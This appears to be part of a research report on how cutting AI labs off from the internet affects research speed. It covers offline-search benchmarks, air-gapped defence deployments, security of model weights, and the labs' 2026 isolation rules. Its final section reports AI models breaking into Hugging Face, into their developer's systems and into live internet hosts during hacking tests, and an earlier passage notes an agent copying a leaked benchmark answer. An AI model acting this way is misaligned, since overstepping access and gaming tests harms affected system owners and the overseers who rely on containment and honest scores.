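| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Seed 2.0 | 50.2% | 58.2% | 8.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
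| MedXpertQA, expert medical questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |

The DeepSeek, MiniMax and Seed scores come from tests that allowed four attempts, so they are higher than single-attempt scores would be. The models in those tests could also run calculations in a Python sandbox. An isolated system can run Python just as well, so part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from Python rather than the internet. The Tongyi results are better evidence of what internet access adds, because only web search changed.

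Search barely helps with some hard questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three agents from the search company Perplexity with and without web access. With search, the Deep Research agent's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, search made almost no difference to any of the agents, because their success depended on whether they could work out the answer.

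### How much an offline copy recovers

A developer can cut off live access and still let its model search stored pages. The recovered share is the part of the benefit of live search that the offline copy preserves:

recovered share = (offline score − score without search) / (live score − score without search)

If a model scores 20 per cent without search, 60 per cent with an offline copy and 70 per cent with live search, the copy recovers 40 of the 50 percentage points that live search adds, so the recovered share is 0.8. A share of 1 means that the copy is as good as the live web for those questions, and 0 means that the copy adds nothing.

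In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. At each step, a model could write a query, read three passages, and then search again or answer. It earned a reward only if its final answer was right. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for the same model trained to reason without searching.

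*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training method to the same 7-billion-parameter model with live Google search. The model averaged 39.5 per cent on the same seven question sets, compared with 27.2 per cent for a version trained without search. Using each paper's own baseline, the recovered share is (43.1 − 27.6) / (39.5 − 27.2), or about 1.26, so a seven-year-old copy of an encyclopaedia apparently worked better than live Google search.

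This result is unlikely to hold elsewhere, because several of the seven sets consist of questions written from Wikipedia articles, so a copy of Wikipedia contains nearly everything the model needs and little else. The two teams' tests also differed. On PopQA, one of the seven sets, the model trained without search scored 20.2 per cent in one paper and 27.4 per cent in the other, and the live version read five search results at a time instead of three. Part of the difference between their results therefore comes from the questions and set-up, so the recovered share is approximate. An exact figure would require the same model, questions and marking, with only the source of the pages changed.

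BrowseComp is a harder test for an offline copy because its clues come from all over the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. To build the collection, the team gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence. The team also added misleading pages on related subjects, so each question had about six useful documents and 76 distracting ones.

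BrowseComp-Plus includes only 830 of the 1,266 questions. The team dropped 137 because it could not download at least one page that o3 cited, sometimes because o3 had made up the address. Another 175 failed the human checks, mostly because nobody could find enough evidence. BrowseComp-Plus therefore measures how well a model can use a copy of web pages that contains the answer, but not how often a copy made in advance would contain it.

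Accuracy depended heavily on the search engine. GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of questions correctly with an engine that matched keywords and 70.1 per cent with one that matched passages by meaning. The weaker GPT-4.1 scored 14.6 and 35.4 per cent, and its score with the second engine rose to 43.6 per cent when it could open whole documents instead of reading only the beginning. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the right documents, it answered 93.5 per cent correctly. A developer could therefore lose more accuracy by building a poor search engine for its offline copy than by giving up live access.

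Searching more can make up for some of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, scored 13.4 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus at its lowest reasoning setting, where it made about two searches per question. At its highest setting, it made 24 searches per question and scored 34.6 per cent. An isolated project with plenty of chips could search this much, since no outside provider would charge it for each search.

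*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) ran the same agent software on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and on the live web, where it tested four agents on 200 BrowseComp questions. Failure to find the necessary evidence accounted for 68 to 88 per cent of the agents' errors on the live web, and was also the main cause of errors with the fixed collection. Live access evidently didn't solve the problem of finding the right page. The comparison is tentative, because another AI model judged whether the live agents had found enough evidence and only four agents were tested.

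### Missing pages and new facts

A realistic offline copy is much larger than 100,000 documents and doesn't come with the answers already in it. Chen and colleagues added general web pages until their collection held 9.8 million documents. With the better search engine, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent, because there was more irrelevant material to search through. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per cent. *CORE* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the benchmark, which is closer to what an isolated laboratory would have. The test has only 57 questions, so each one is worth nearly two percentage points.

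A copy that lacks the right page may be worse than no copy. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested models on BrowseComp-Plus after removing every document that supported the answer, so the search engine returned only irrelevant or misleading pages. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 26.1 per cent when they answered from memory to 6.2 per cent when they searched this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 per cent, which would make the recovered share negative. The models mainly searched for support for their own guesses, and they often abandoned correct guesses when they found none.

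The experiment exaggerates the danger because it removed exactly the pages that matter and kept all the distractions, which an ordinary offline copy would not do. Even so, a model that treats the copy as complete may reject a true answer because the page supporting it is missing. A developer should therefore train the model to recognise when the copy lacks the information it needs and to ask staff for the missing document.

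The age of the copy matters most for recent events. The main part of *LiveBrowseComp* is 335 human-written questions, each of which depends on facts from the 90 days before it was written. They cover topics such as new films, sports matches, earthquakes and software flaws, but not events that made world news. Checkers removed a question if it could be answered from older pages alone, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

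Every model scored below 2 per cent on these questions without search. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, so a model that got 70 per cent on BrowseComp would get roughly 30 to 45 per cent on these questions, nearly all of it from searching. An offline copy of the web more than 90 days old would recover almost none of that gain, but a copy updated every night through a data diode that only lets data in might recover most of it.

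AI research probably falls between these extremes. Much of the mathematics and programming it uses is years old, and a capable model will have learned it in training, but a new training method or a newly discovered fault in a software library may be only a week old, too recent for the model to have learned. So the recovered share would be high for most of the work and close to zero for a few items, some of which could be worth more than everything else the system read that month.

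### Learning to search without the live web

The recovered share can be higher for training than for use, because a model can practise searching on invented pages. Sun and colleagues used one language model to simulate Google for another. The simulated search engine answered each query with five short documents. A word in its instructions made them either useful or useless, and the team increased the proportion of useless ones during training, so the searches became harder for the learner.

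The main comparison used Qwen-2.5-3B, a learner with 3 billion parameters. It averaged 18.5 per cent on the seven question sets when trained to reason without search, and 32.8 per cent when trained with real Google searches. The simulators had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the team gave some of them extra training on records of real searches.

| What the learner practised on | Average score | Recovered share |
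|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, no extra training | 29.4% | 0.76 |
| 3-billion-parameter simulator, extra training | 30.5% | 0.84 |
| 7-billion-parameter simulator, extra training | 33.5% | 1.05 |
| 14-billion-parameter simulator, extra training | 34.5% | 1.12 |
| The same 14-billion-parameter simulator, with half the documents useless throughout | 32.6% | 0.98 |
| Google | 32.8% | 1 |

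The last two rows help explain why the largest simulator outperformed Google. Its advantage disappeared when the searches did not get gradually harder. The simulator let the team control the difficulty, which they could not do with Google's results, but its pages were not inherently better than real ones.

All the learners used live Google search in the final test, so the table shows only that training can do without it. The simulators' instructions also included the correct answer to each practice question, so that they could write documents containing it. This works for trivia, but a real research project could not supply answers that nobody at the isolated site knows, such as how a rival reduced its training costs last week. And someone had to go online at least once to collect the real searches that the better simulators learned from.

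Work in 2026 has mostly used stored or purpose-built material and tested larger tasks. In the most direct comparison, *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) trained two otherwise identical models that search with images as well as text, one on a local copy of Wikipedia and the other on live Google results. The model trained on live results scored 1.88 percentage points higher on average across five benchmarks, and the model trained on the local copy reached over 96 per cent of that score.

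The 96 per cent figure overstates how much of the benefit of search the local model kept, because it includes questions that the model could have answered without searching. Suppose the live version scored 50 per cent, the local one 48.1 per cent and a version without search 30 per cent. The local model would keep 96 per cent of the score but only 18.1/20, or about 91 per cent, of the benefit of search, which is still a small loss. Both models trained for only one pass through the data, and a longer run might widen or close the gap.

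Other experiments point the same way, though none isolates the effect of live training as neatly:

- *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research agent with fewer than 10 billion parameters entirely offline and reported competitive results when it later used live search.
- *SAGE* (2026) trained models on questions generated from Wikipedia, then tested them with Google. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, they scored 36 and 50 per cent higher in relative terms than models of the same size trained on the best existing data. The comparison was between two sets of training questions, so it shows that the skill carries over to Google but not how live training would have done.
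- *SearchGym* (2026) reported better results from a simulated environment than from an agent trained on the web, whose search fees came to more than $500 for each training run.
- *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) used a stored snapshot of the web from 2022 for practice and switched to live search for the test. The snapshot made it possible to repeat the same training conditions exactly.

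Isolation can even make this part of the work faster, so *d* could be negative here. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, local training was about 13 times as fast as training with live search. *LiteResearcher* (2026) built a local collection of about 32 million pages from more than a million sites, and its agent made 73.2 million searches and page requests during training. Each search took about 0.15 seconds, a tenth of the time of an online search engine, and opening a page was 46 times as fast as with a commercial service.

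The advantage would be smaller for a company that already runs its own search engine, because the academic teams were paying to use other people's search engines and waiting for the results. OpenAI's "offline world" applies the same idea to agents that use browsers and other software. A realistic copy is harder to build there because a shop or booking site, unlike a stored article, has to respond to what the agent does.

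Even simple pages can cause an agent trouble when it moves from saved copies to the live web. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared snapshots of websites from the early 2010s with the same sites in November 2025. It used 100 pages on which the required fact had not changed, so any loss of accuracy came from changes in the rest of the page. With GPT-4o, the ordinary methods for extracting the fact lost about 15 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, and the paper's own method lost about 8 per cent. More recent snapshots should cause less trouble, but a developer that trains its agents offline would still be wise to test them on current pages before relying on them.

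### When the web contains the answers

Live access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Han and colleagues found that Perplexity's agents sometimes came across test questions with the correct answers, which users had uploaded to Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI's agents later broke into. The agents found them for about 3.4 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, 1 per cent of SimpleQA and between 1.9 and 4.2 per cent of GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the uploaded answer was different and switched to the uploaded one.

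The team then blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 per cent. Since the problem affected only 3.4 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam, the effect on the whole exam was at most about half a percentage point. That is enough to change the order of two closely matched models, but it explains very little of the threefold increase in score with search.

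Blocking one site did not remove every copy of the answers. The team also limited searches to pages published before each test came out, which roughly imitates using an offline copy of the web made on that date. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, the agents still did much better with these limited searches than without search, but worse than with the whole web. The gap between limited and full search may come partly from leaked answers on other sites and partly from new information. The date filter was also imperfect because some pages have no date.

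Medical exams were far more exposed. Wang and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved answers from sources such as forums and exam-preparation sites for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so most of those leaks probably made no difference to its score.

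Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4 per cent on their questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8 per cent on all 149 questions and 20.8 per cent on those for which its searches turned up no suspicious site. But those questions may have been harder. They detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, so unless some leaks went undetected, copying could have added at most about two percentage points.

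They recommend testing agents in isolated environments, where every model searches the same material. But an offline copy can still contain the test answers. An agent from the company Valyu, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78 per cent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A developer therefore has to remove the answers from the copy as well as cut the connection. Isolation then gives a more accurate evaluation than live access, and the developer loses little unless the test is meant to show how the model handles the real web.

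### From answering questions to doing research

All of these experiments measure what a model gains from incoming information. The model sends search queries and someone grades its answer, but it doesn't win customers, order parts or persuade ministers. Even with a recovered share of 1, a connected rival would therefore still have whatever income and influence its system gained by acting on the outside world. The results bear on the first claim, that an isolated research system loses value, but hardly at all on the claim that a decisive lead requires connection.

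They are also an imperfect guide to research, which involves much more than finding facts. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, comes closer. It asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The agent can browse the internet, except for a list of blocked sites for each paper, including any that hold the paper's original code. The blocklist addresses the same problem as blocking Hugging Face. But because the agent can still use other sites, a high score doesn't establish that it could have done the work in isolation. It may have looked up documentation or downloaded something it needed.

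Staff could supply much of that in advance. A project that reproduces published papers needs programming libraries, public data sets, existing models and the papers themselves, all of which fit on disks. But the system may unexpectedly need a data set that nobody thought to copy. A better experiment would give the same agent the same research tasks with live access, with a well-stocked offline copy and with neither. It would record whether the agent succeeded and how long each task took, because the time determines *d*.

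Suppose a project has 200 one-hour steps, and the offline copy has what the system needs for all but six of them, which would be excellent by the standards of the search benchmarks. If staff take a day to fetch each missing item and the system waits, the project takes 344 hours instead of 200, and *d* is 0.42. If the system does other useful work in the meantime and loses only an hour per item, the project takes 206 hours and *d* is 0.03. The four-month lead from the race formulas would last less than ten months in the first case and more than 11 years in the second.

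## Experience with disconnected networks in defence and security

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories already use AI on networks disconnected from the internet. They do this to protect their secrets, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models because of what the models might do outside. But the daily difficulties are similar, because staff have to bring in every new model, file and program.

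### What users gain from a closed network

A company that runs a model in the cloud can see every question its customers ask. In a paper sponsored by the US Air Force's AI programme, Viggh and Tsagaratos give the example of Samsung, whose confidential source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and of hidden biases in a supplier's model that could sway commanders or executives.

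An air gap protects against leaks much better than against biased models or malicious instructions. Questions typed into a disconnected model stay in the building. But a model trained by an outside company brings its biases with it, and a document that someone carries in can still contain malicious instructions. Those instructions would have trouble sending anything out, but they could still mislead an analyst.

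The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a model on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which has 2,560 combined CPU-GPU processors. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on it. Researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine and planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other things. Because the model runs on the laboratory's own processors, its weights are inside the closed network, and the scientists can give it material that they could not send to a company.

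The announcement lists uses but no measured gains. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said during a visit that work which once took years could happen in months, but he was expressing a supplier's hope for its product. The move also ended Venado's unclassified research, which in the machine's first year had covered new materials, disease treatment and electricity grids. Los Alamos then reserved Venado for national security. Isolating it meant the laboratory needed a second computer for basic science, and it planned another AI machine for that work in 2026.

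Some intelligence work is well suited to a closed network. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes analysts who compare photographs with exact descriptions in technical manuals, some of them hundreds of pages long. A model with the manuals on a local disk can find the right passage and show the analyst where it came from. The public web would add little, so the recovered share, as defined in the search experiments, should be close to 1. However, the most capable models run in the cloud, which the analysts are not allowed to use.

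A weaker model may be good enough for much routine military work. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) presents a small air-gapped model for military tasks that can run on equipment in the field. Its developers report that it matches GPT-5 on these tasks, but they also built benchmarks for it, so the result needs an outside check. If the result holds up, a force that does routine work offline loses less capability than general model rankings suggest.

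### The thirty-day target

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, considers old models a serious disadvantage. In a memorandum of 9 January, it stated that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). It told its AI office to get suppliers' latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. In the same memorandum, it set up a monthly board that can waive any approval rule not required by law, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its makers intend.

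The target would be a large change. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts it with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to its air-gapped cloud for top-secret work. Several later cases were faster, though only one involved a classified network.

| Model | Destination | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's air-gapped top-secret cloud | 18 months | Microsoft's time to make it available |
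| o3 | Venado, on a classified network | At most four and a half months | Public release to the laboratory's announcement |
| GPT-5.4 | Amazon's cloud for government users | About three months | Public release to availability |
| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, for unclassified military work | Six to seven months | Start of work to launch |
| Grok | GenAI.mil | More than eight months | Announced plan to launch |

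None of these delays comes close to the 30-day target, but they are a poor test of it. The first two came before the target, and Amazon's government cloud also serves other departments. The launches of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the military's main portal for AI tools, were first installations, and updating a model already in place should be quicker. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) gives a hint of this on the classified side, reporting that users of the targeting and planning system Maven had already seen newer versions of ChatGPT by September 2026. It is not known how much newer those versions were or how long after release they arrived.

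The Los Alamos figure also depends on sensible wording. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promised "o1 or another o-series model", which allowed the laboratory to install o3 when it became available. If the agreement had named only o1, the scientists might have started with a model that was already outdated. Even so, OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that it was running o3.

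### Why installation takes so long

Copying the weights is probably a small part of installing a model on a disconnected network. A former defence official called the preparation "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff have to find enough computing power, record each user's security permissions, gather the data the model will work with and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. In June 2026 OpenAI expected the military version of ChatGPT to be ready in early July, but it went live on 31 August.

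Some of the delay could therefore be cut without weakening the barrier. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that in July 2026 the department was testing AI agents that write the paperwork for software approvals. But the search for ways in and out is what makes the isolation trustworthy, and a 30-day deadline puts pressure on that search too. A board that can waive checks behaves much like a competitor in the race models, which gives up safety when it fears falling behind.

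Contracts also affect which AI models are available on classified networks. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot from a leading company on the US military's classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. The Department of War then fell out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and ordered its staff to remove the company's products. By May, it had agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on networks for secret and more sensitive work, according to its announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. In September, more than six months after the break, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models.

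Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, thought it was a mistake to rely on one model regardless of the dispute, because its supplier might have fallen behind the frontier. He thought the leading model changed every month, maybe every week. A connected company can try a new supplier in an afternoon, but on a classified network the second supplier's model has to be installed already, so the operator must pay for and check several models to have one good one.

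### What a month's delay costs

Suppose the best available model changes every six weeks and installation always takes 30 days. Users on the closed network would have the newest model for 12 days out of every 42. If installation took four and a half months, they would always be three or four models behind.

How much the delay matters depends on how much the models differ. If capability doubled every four months, the newest model would be 2<sup>*t*/4</sup> times as capable as the one available to users after a delay of *t* months. That is 1.2 times as capable for a delay of one month, 2.2 times for four and a half months and 23 times for 18 months. A single number is a crude measure of capability, and an analyst looking up an aircraft part may notice no difference between the models available after one month and after four and a half.

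A delay in getting new models is a disadvantage only if the opponent gets them sooner. The danger is greatest where the opponent can use a public model on the day it comes out. A hacker could do that while the people defending a classified network waited for their approved version. In weapons design, the opponent is another slow organisation, so a month's delay matters much less.

The department's 30-day target is also measured from public release, so states that buy their AI this way are always behind their suppliers. If a developer first uses its best model privately for three months, a force that meets the target is four months behind that developer.

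### Data from outside, and tools inside

Military networks that are closed to the internet can still carry current information, such as intelligence reports, satellite images and messages from units in the field. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models in classified environments have helped analyse targets in Iran. That work needs current data, which the military gets from its own sources. An isolated AI laboratory has no similar private source of news about its field, so losing the internet would affect it more.

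Other jobs do depend on civilians. An OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command could use ChatGPT to plan disaster relief with the civilian emergency agency, and that logistics staff could use it to reconcile supply reports. If a contractor's lorry breaks down, someone has to record it in the system. One defence official said he liked Gemini for searching and collecting material from certain sources. The department has put this kind of work on GenAI.mil, which handles sensitive but unclassified information. It has thus divided its uses by network, as a careful AI developer might.

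In combat, it can be difficult to reach the model at all. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be a good fit for fighting. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly says that troops on field exercises may be unable to reach a large cloud centre. Even a unit on the same closed network as an excellent model could lose contact with it when the radio link fails. Small models that run on local equipment exist for this reason. A developer's isolated data centre would not have this problem.

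Users may also lose more from missing tools than from missing web pages. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was about GenAI.mil, which is not air-gapped but did not let the official connect other programs to the model, build agents or have the model read email. All of these could exist on a closed network if somebody installed them.

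This is one anonymous official's estimate, and the department's account is much more positive. It reported that by May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the portal and created hundreds of thousands of agents, and that many tasks had gone from taking months to taking days. The official presumably meant something more capable by "agent". The department also counted tens of millions of prompts in five months, which is between 15 and 75 per person, or at most a few a week. This suggests that many people have tried a chatbot but the department has not yet reorganised its work around one.

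An AI company that isolated its research would be better placed at the start because it could install its own best agents. But its engineers could use an outside product only if its maker agreed to supply a version for the closed network. They would have to negotiate for each product, run it themselves and keep it up to date, and this work would grow as people relied on more AI tools.

### Keeping a lead by keeping the weights

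Isolation may help preserve a lead by making an AI system's weights harder to steal, although so far it has looked like a disadvantage. Aschenbrenner wanted air-gapped data centres partly to prevent such theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research institute RAND Corporation, grades levels of protection by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker |
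|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Isolation becomes central at the fifth level, which calls for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network and severely limiting what the surrounding hardware can transmit. RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach this level. The SL5 Task Force, an outside group, has since been working out how a frontier developer could meet the standard.

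Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined what such protection would involve for a national project. Their firm, Gladstone AI, spent a year on the study and interviewed over 100 specialists, including staff of AI companies and former intelligence operators. They expected the protection to be expensive and disruptive. Key data centre parts come from China, and moving their production to the United States would take years. They also argued that a developer cannot add security at the end, since it may be too late by then to redesign a chip or construct a secure building.

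Staffing may be harder still. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier companies are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government puts pressure on people with family or money in China, including US citizens. A rule based on nationality would therefore miss some of the people they worry about and exclude many who have done nothing wrong. To take an invented example, if a closed project had to do without a fifth of a company's researchers and output fell in proportion, it would lose 20 per cent of its speed, in addition to any delays from working on a disconnected network. The loss might be smaller if chips, rather than people, limited how many experiments the company could run.

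A former OpenAI researcher offered a guess about why companies had not already accepted this trade-off. He thought OpenAI's leaders expected little punishment for weak security, whereas strong security might make them fall behind and lose their chance of glory. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, but his guess fits Gan's model, in which a company bears the whole cost of a delay and gets only part of the benefit.

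Harris and Harris argue that America has no lead to lose until the companies are secure, which is too strong. Their own sources claimed that foreign states had regularly stolen leading models' weights before 2024, yet OpenAI still spoke of a "temporary capability lead" in 2026. Either the thefts were rarer than the sources believed, or a thief needs more than the weights to catch up. A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model, and the model goes out of date.

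### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI argued the opposite in May 2024, saying that nearly all the benefit to society from model weights comes from their use online. Customers have to be able to send requests to the computers that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on their own systems to develop the next model. Weights are useful only once a computer has loaded them. The company contrasted them with secrets that can stay offline for good because their owners seldom need to take them out, such as the master keys behind website security certificates and the cryptocurrency keys in "cold wallets".

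But the statement is a weak argument against isolating research models, because "online" covers two kinds of connection here. Customers need to reach a model over the internet, while researchers need only a connection to the computer it runs on, which is how the scientists at Los Alamos use o3.

OpenAI mostly proposed ways to protect weights that stay in use. It wanted chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are loaded, bans on carrying storage devices in or out of data centres, and rules requiring two people for sensitive actions. It was also interested in remote switches that could cut off a data centre or wipe its data during a break-in.

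A year later the company had reportedly become stricter. Digital Watch's *OpenAI locks down operations after DeepSeek model concerns* reports that OpenAI introduced fingerprint scans, moved some work to offline servers and required approval for internet access. Only approved staff could discuss a sensitive project such as o1, and only in certain areas. OpenAI was responding to a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

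Keeping a server offline does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only to train a model on the answers that any customer can get. The new rules could protect unreleased models and research ideas. To stop a rival from learning from a released model, OpenAI would have had to restrict who could use it, and would have given up the income and the public benefit that the company had stressed the year before.

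### When protection is worth the slowdown

A simple calculation with invented numbers puts theft and delay on the same scale. A developer is six months ahead, and each year there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival steals its work and wipes out the lead. If the developer stays connected, its expected lead after a year is 6 × 0.7, or 4.2 months.

Isolation reduces the chance of theft to 10 per cent but slows the work by a tenth. By the catch-up formula, a year at that pace reduces the lead by 1.2 months. The expected lead is then (6 − 1.2) × 0.9, or 4.3 months, so isolation is very slightly better than connecting the system. If isolation slows the work by 15 per cent, connecting the system is better.

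| | Connected | Isolated, 10% slower | Isolated, 15% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after a year without theft | 6 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| Chance of no theft | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected lead | 4.2 months | 4.3 months | 3.8 months |

More generally, let *L* be the lead in months, *p* the yearly chance of theft when connected and *q* the chance when isolated. Isolation for a year raises the expected lead if the fraction of speed lost is less than

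(*L*/12) × (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

With the numbers above, the limit is 11 per cent. It rises to 22 per cent for a developer a year ahead and falls to under 6 per cent for one three months ahead. A developer with a long lead has more to protect and is better able to protect it.

Whether isolation helps also depends on how long it lasts. If isolation slows development by 10 per cent, the expected lead after two years is 2.9 months whether or not the developer isolates. After three years, it is 2.1 months if the developer stays connected and 1.7 months if it isolates. The slowdown reduces the lead by 1.2 months every year, while the expected loss from theft shrinks each year because there is less lead to lose. Isolation that is worthwhile for a short, critical period may therefore not be worthwhile as a permanent arrangement.

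The result also depends on the assumption that theft wipes out the whole lead. If theft removes only half of it, the connected developer can expect a lead of 5.1 months after the first year, and the isolated one 4.6 months even with the smaller slowdown. This is more realistic if the thief is short of chips.

Comparing the average lead may be the wrong approach, however. Suppose the developer needs a four-month lead to finish its safety tests before a rival catches up. It has a 70 per cent chance of having that lead if the system is connected and a 90 per cent chance if it is isolated, even with the 15 per cent slowdown that made the average worse. But if it needs five months, it has no chance with an isolated system. A developer should therefore work out what it wants the lead for before deciding how to protect it.

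The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. Professionals interviewed by Harris and Harris thought it quite possible that China would wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then sabotage the company while Chinese firms finished developing the technology. In that case, isolation would be most valuable near the end of development. But if a secure site takes two years to build and the risk is 30 per cent a year, the invented rate used here, a developer that starts building today has only a 49 per cent chance of still having its lead when the site opens.

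Allowing a 10 per cent chance of theft behind the barrier is reasonable, because intruders have breached air-gapped systems before. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cautions that closed nuclear weapons networks can be breached too, and that the less restricted systems around them are easier to reach. A laboratory may use those systems to prepare data or test software before taking it inside. An intruder looking there for a company's AI secrets might also find hints about weapons research.

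### Using a model and training one

Most of the models on these networks were already trained when they were installed. According to The Decoder, until March 2026 the military's commercial language models could process classified material but could not be trained on it. The department then planned to let companies train models on such material in approved data centres, after trials with ordinary commercial satellite images. Each would start from a copy of an existing model, so the most expensive part of the training would already be done.

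Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, a prototype that three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained together. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own files. Software then collected the three sets of weights, averaged them and sent the result back for the next round. This kept the data in place, but the weights had to travel between sites every round. A secret project spread over several data centres would face the same problem, because it would have to keep sending its weights, the file it most needs to protect, between sites.

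Chandler also shows that a closed network can hold information the internet lacks. Siva Rajamanickam, who led the project, said that commercial models often answer the laboratories' questions poorly because they were not trained on the specialised data. Forty years of private test results may be more useful to a weapons designer than an internet connection.

Chandler was a pilot, and nobody has reported training a frontier model from the start on a classified network. Military experience is therefore a poor guide to how much isolation would slow such a project. It even overstates the delay from installing models, because a developer that trained its best model on the isolated network would have it there the day it was finished. The delays would come instead from being cut off from papers, software and colleagues, which the armed forces have hardly had to face because their suppliers do the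 research outside, with internet access.

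## The laboratories that cut off internet access in 2026

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, a change it announced in October 2026, two weeks after Anthropic had ended live access in its internal evaluations. Both companies acted because their models had interfered with other people's computers. They were also changing their monitoring and training methods at the time, so it is hard to tell how much isolation alone has disadvantaged them.

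### From the July breach to the October rules

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability, and they also got into OpenAI's own systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and checked the remaining jobs one at a time before letting them resume. These controls slowed research, according to *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), a summary of the response by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

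Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic explained that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A better barrier would have prevented the first three incidents, but the fourth was possible only because of the decision to connect the model.

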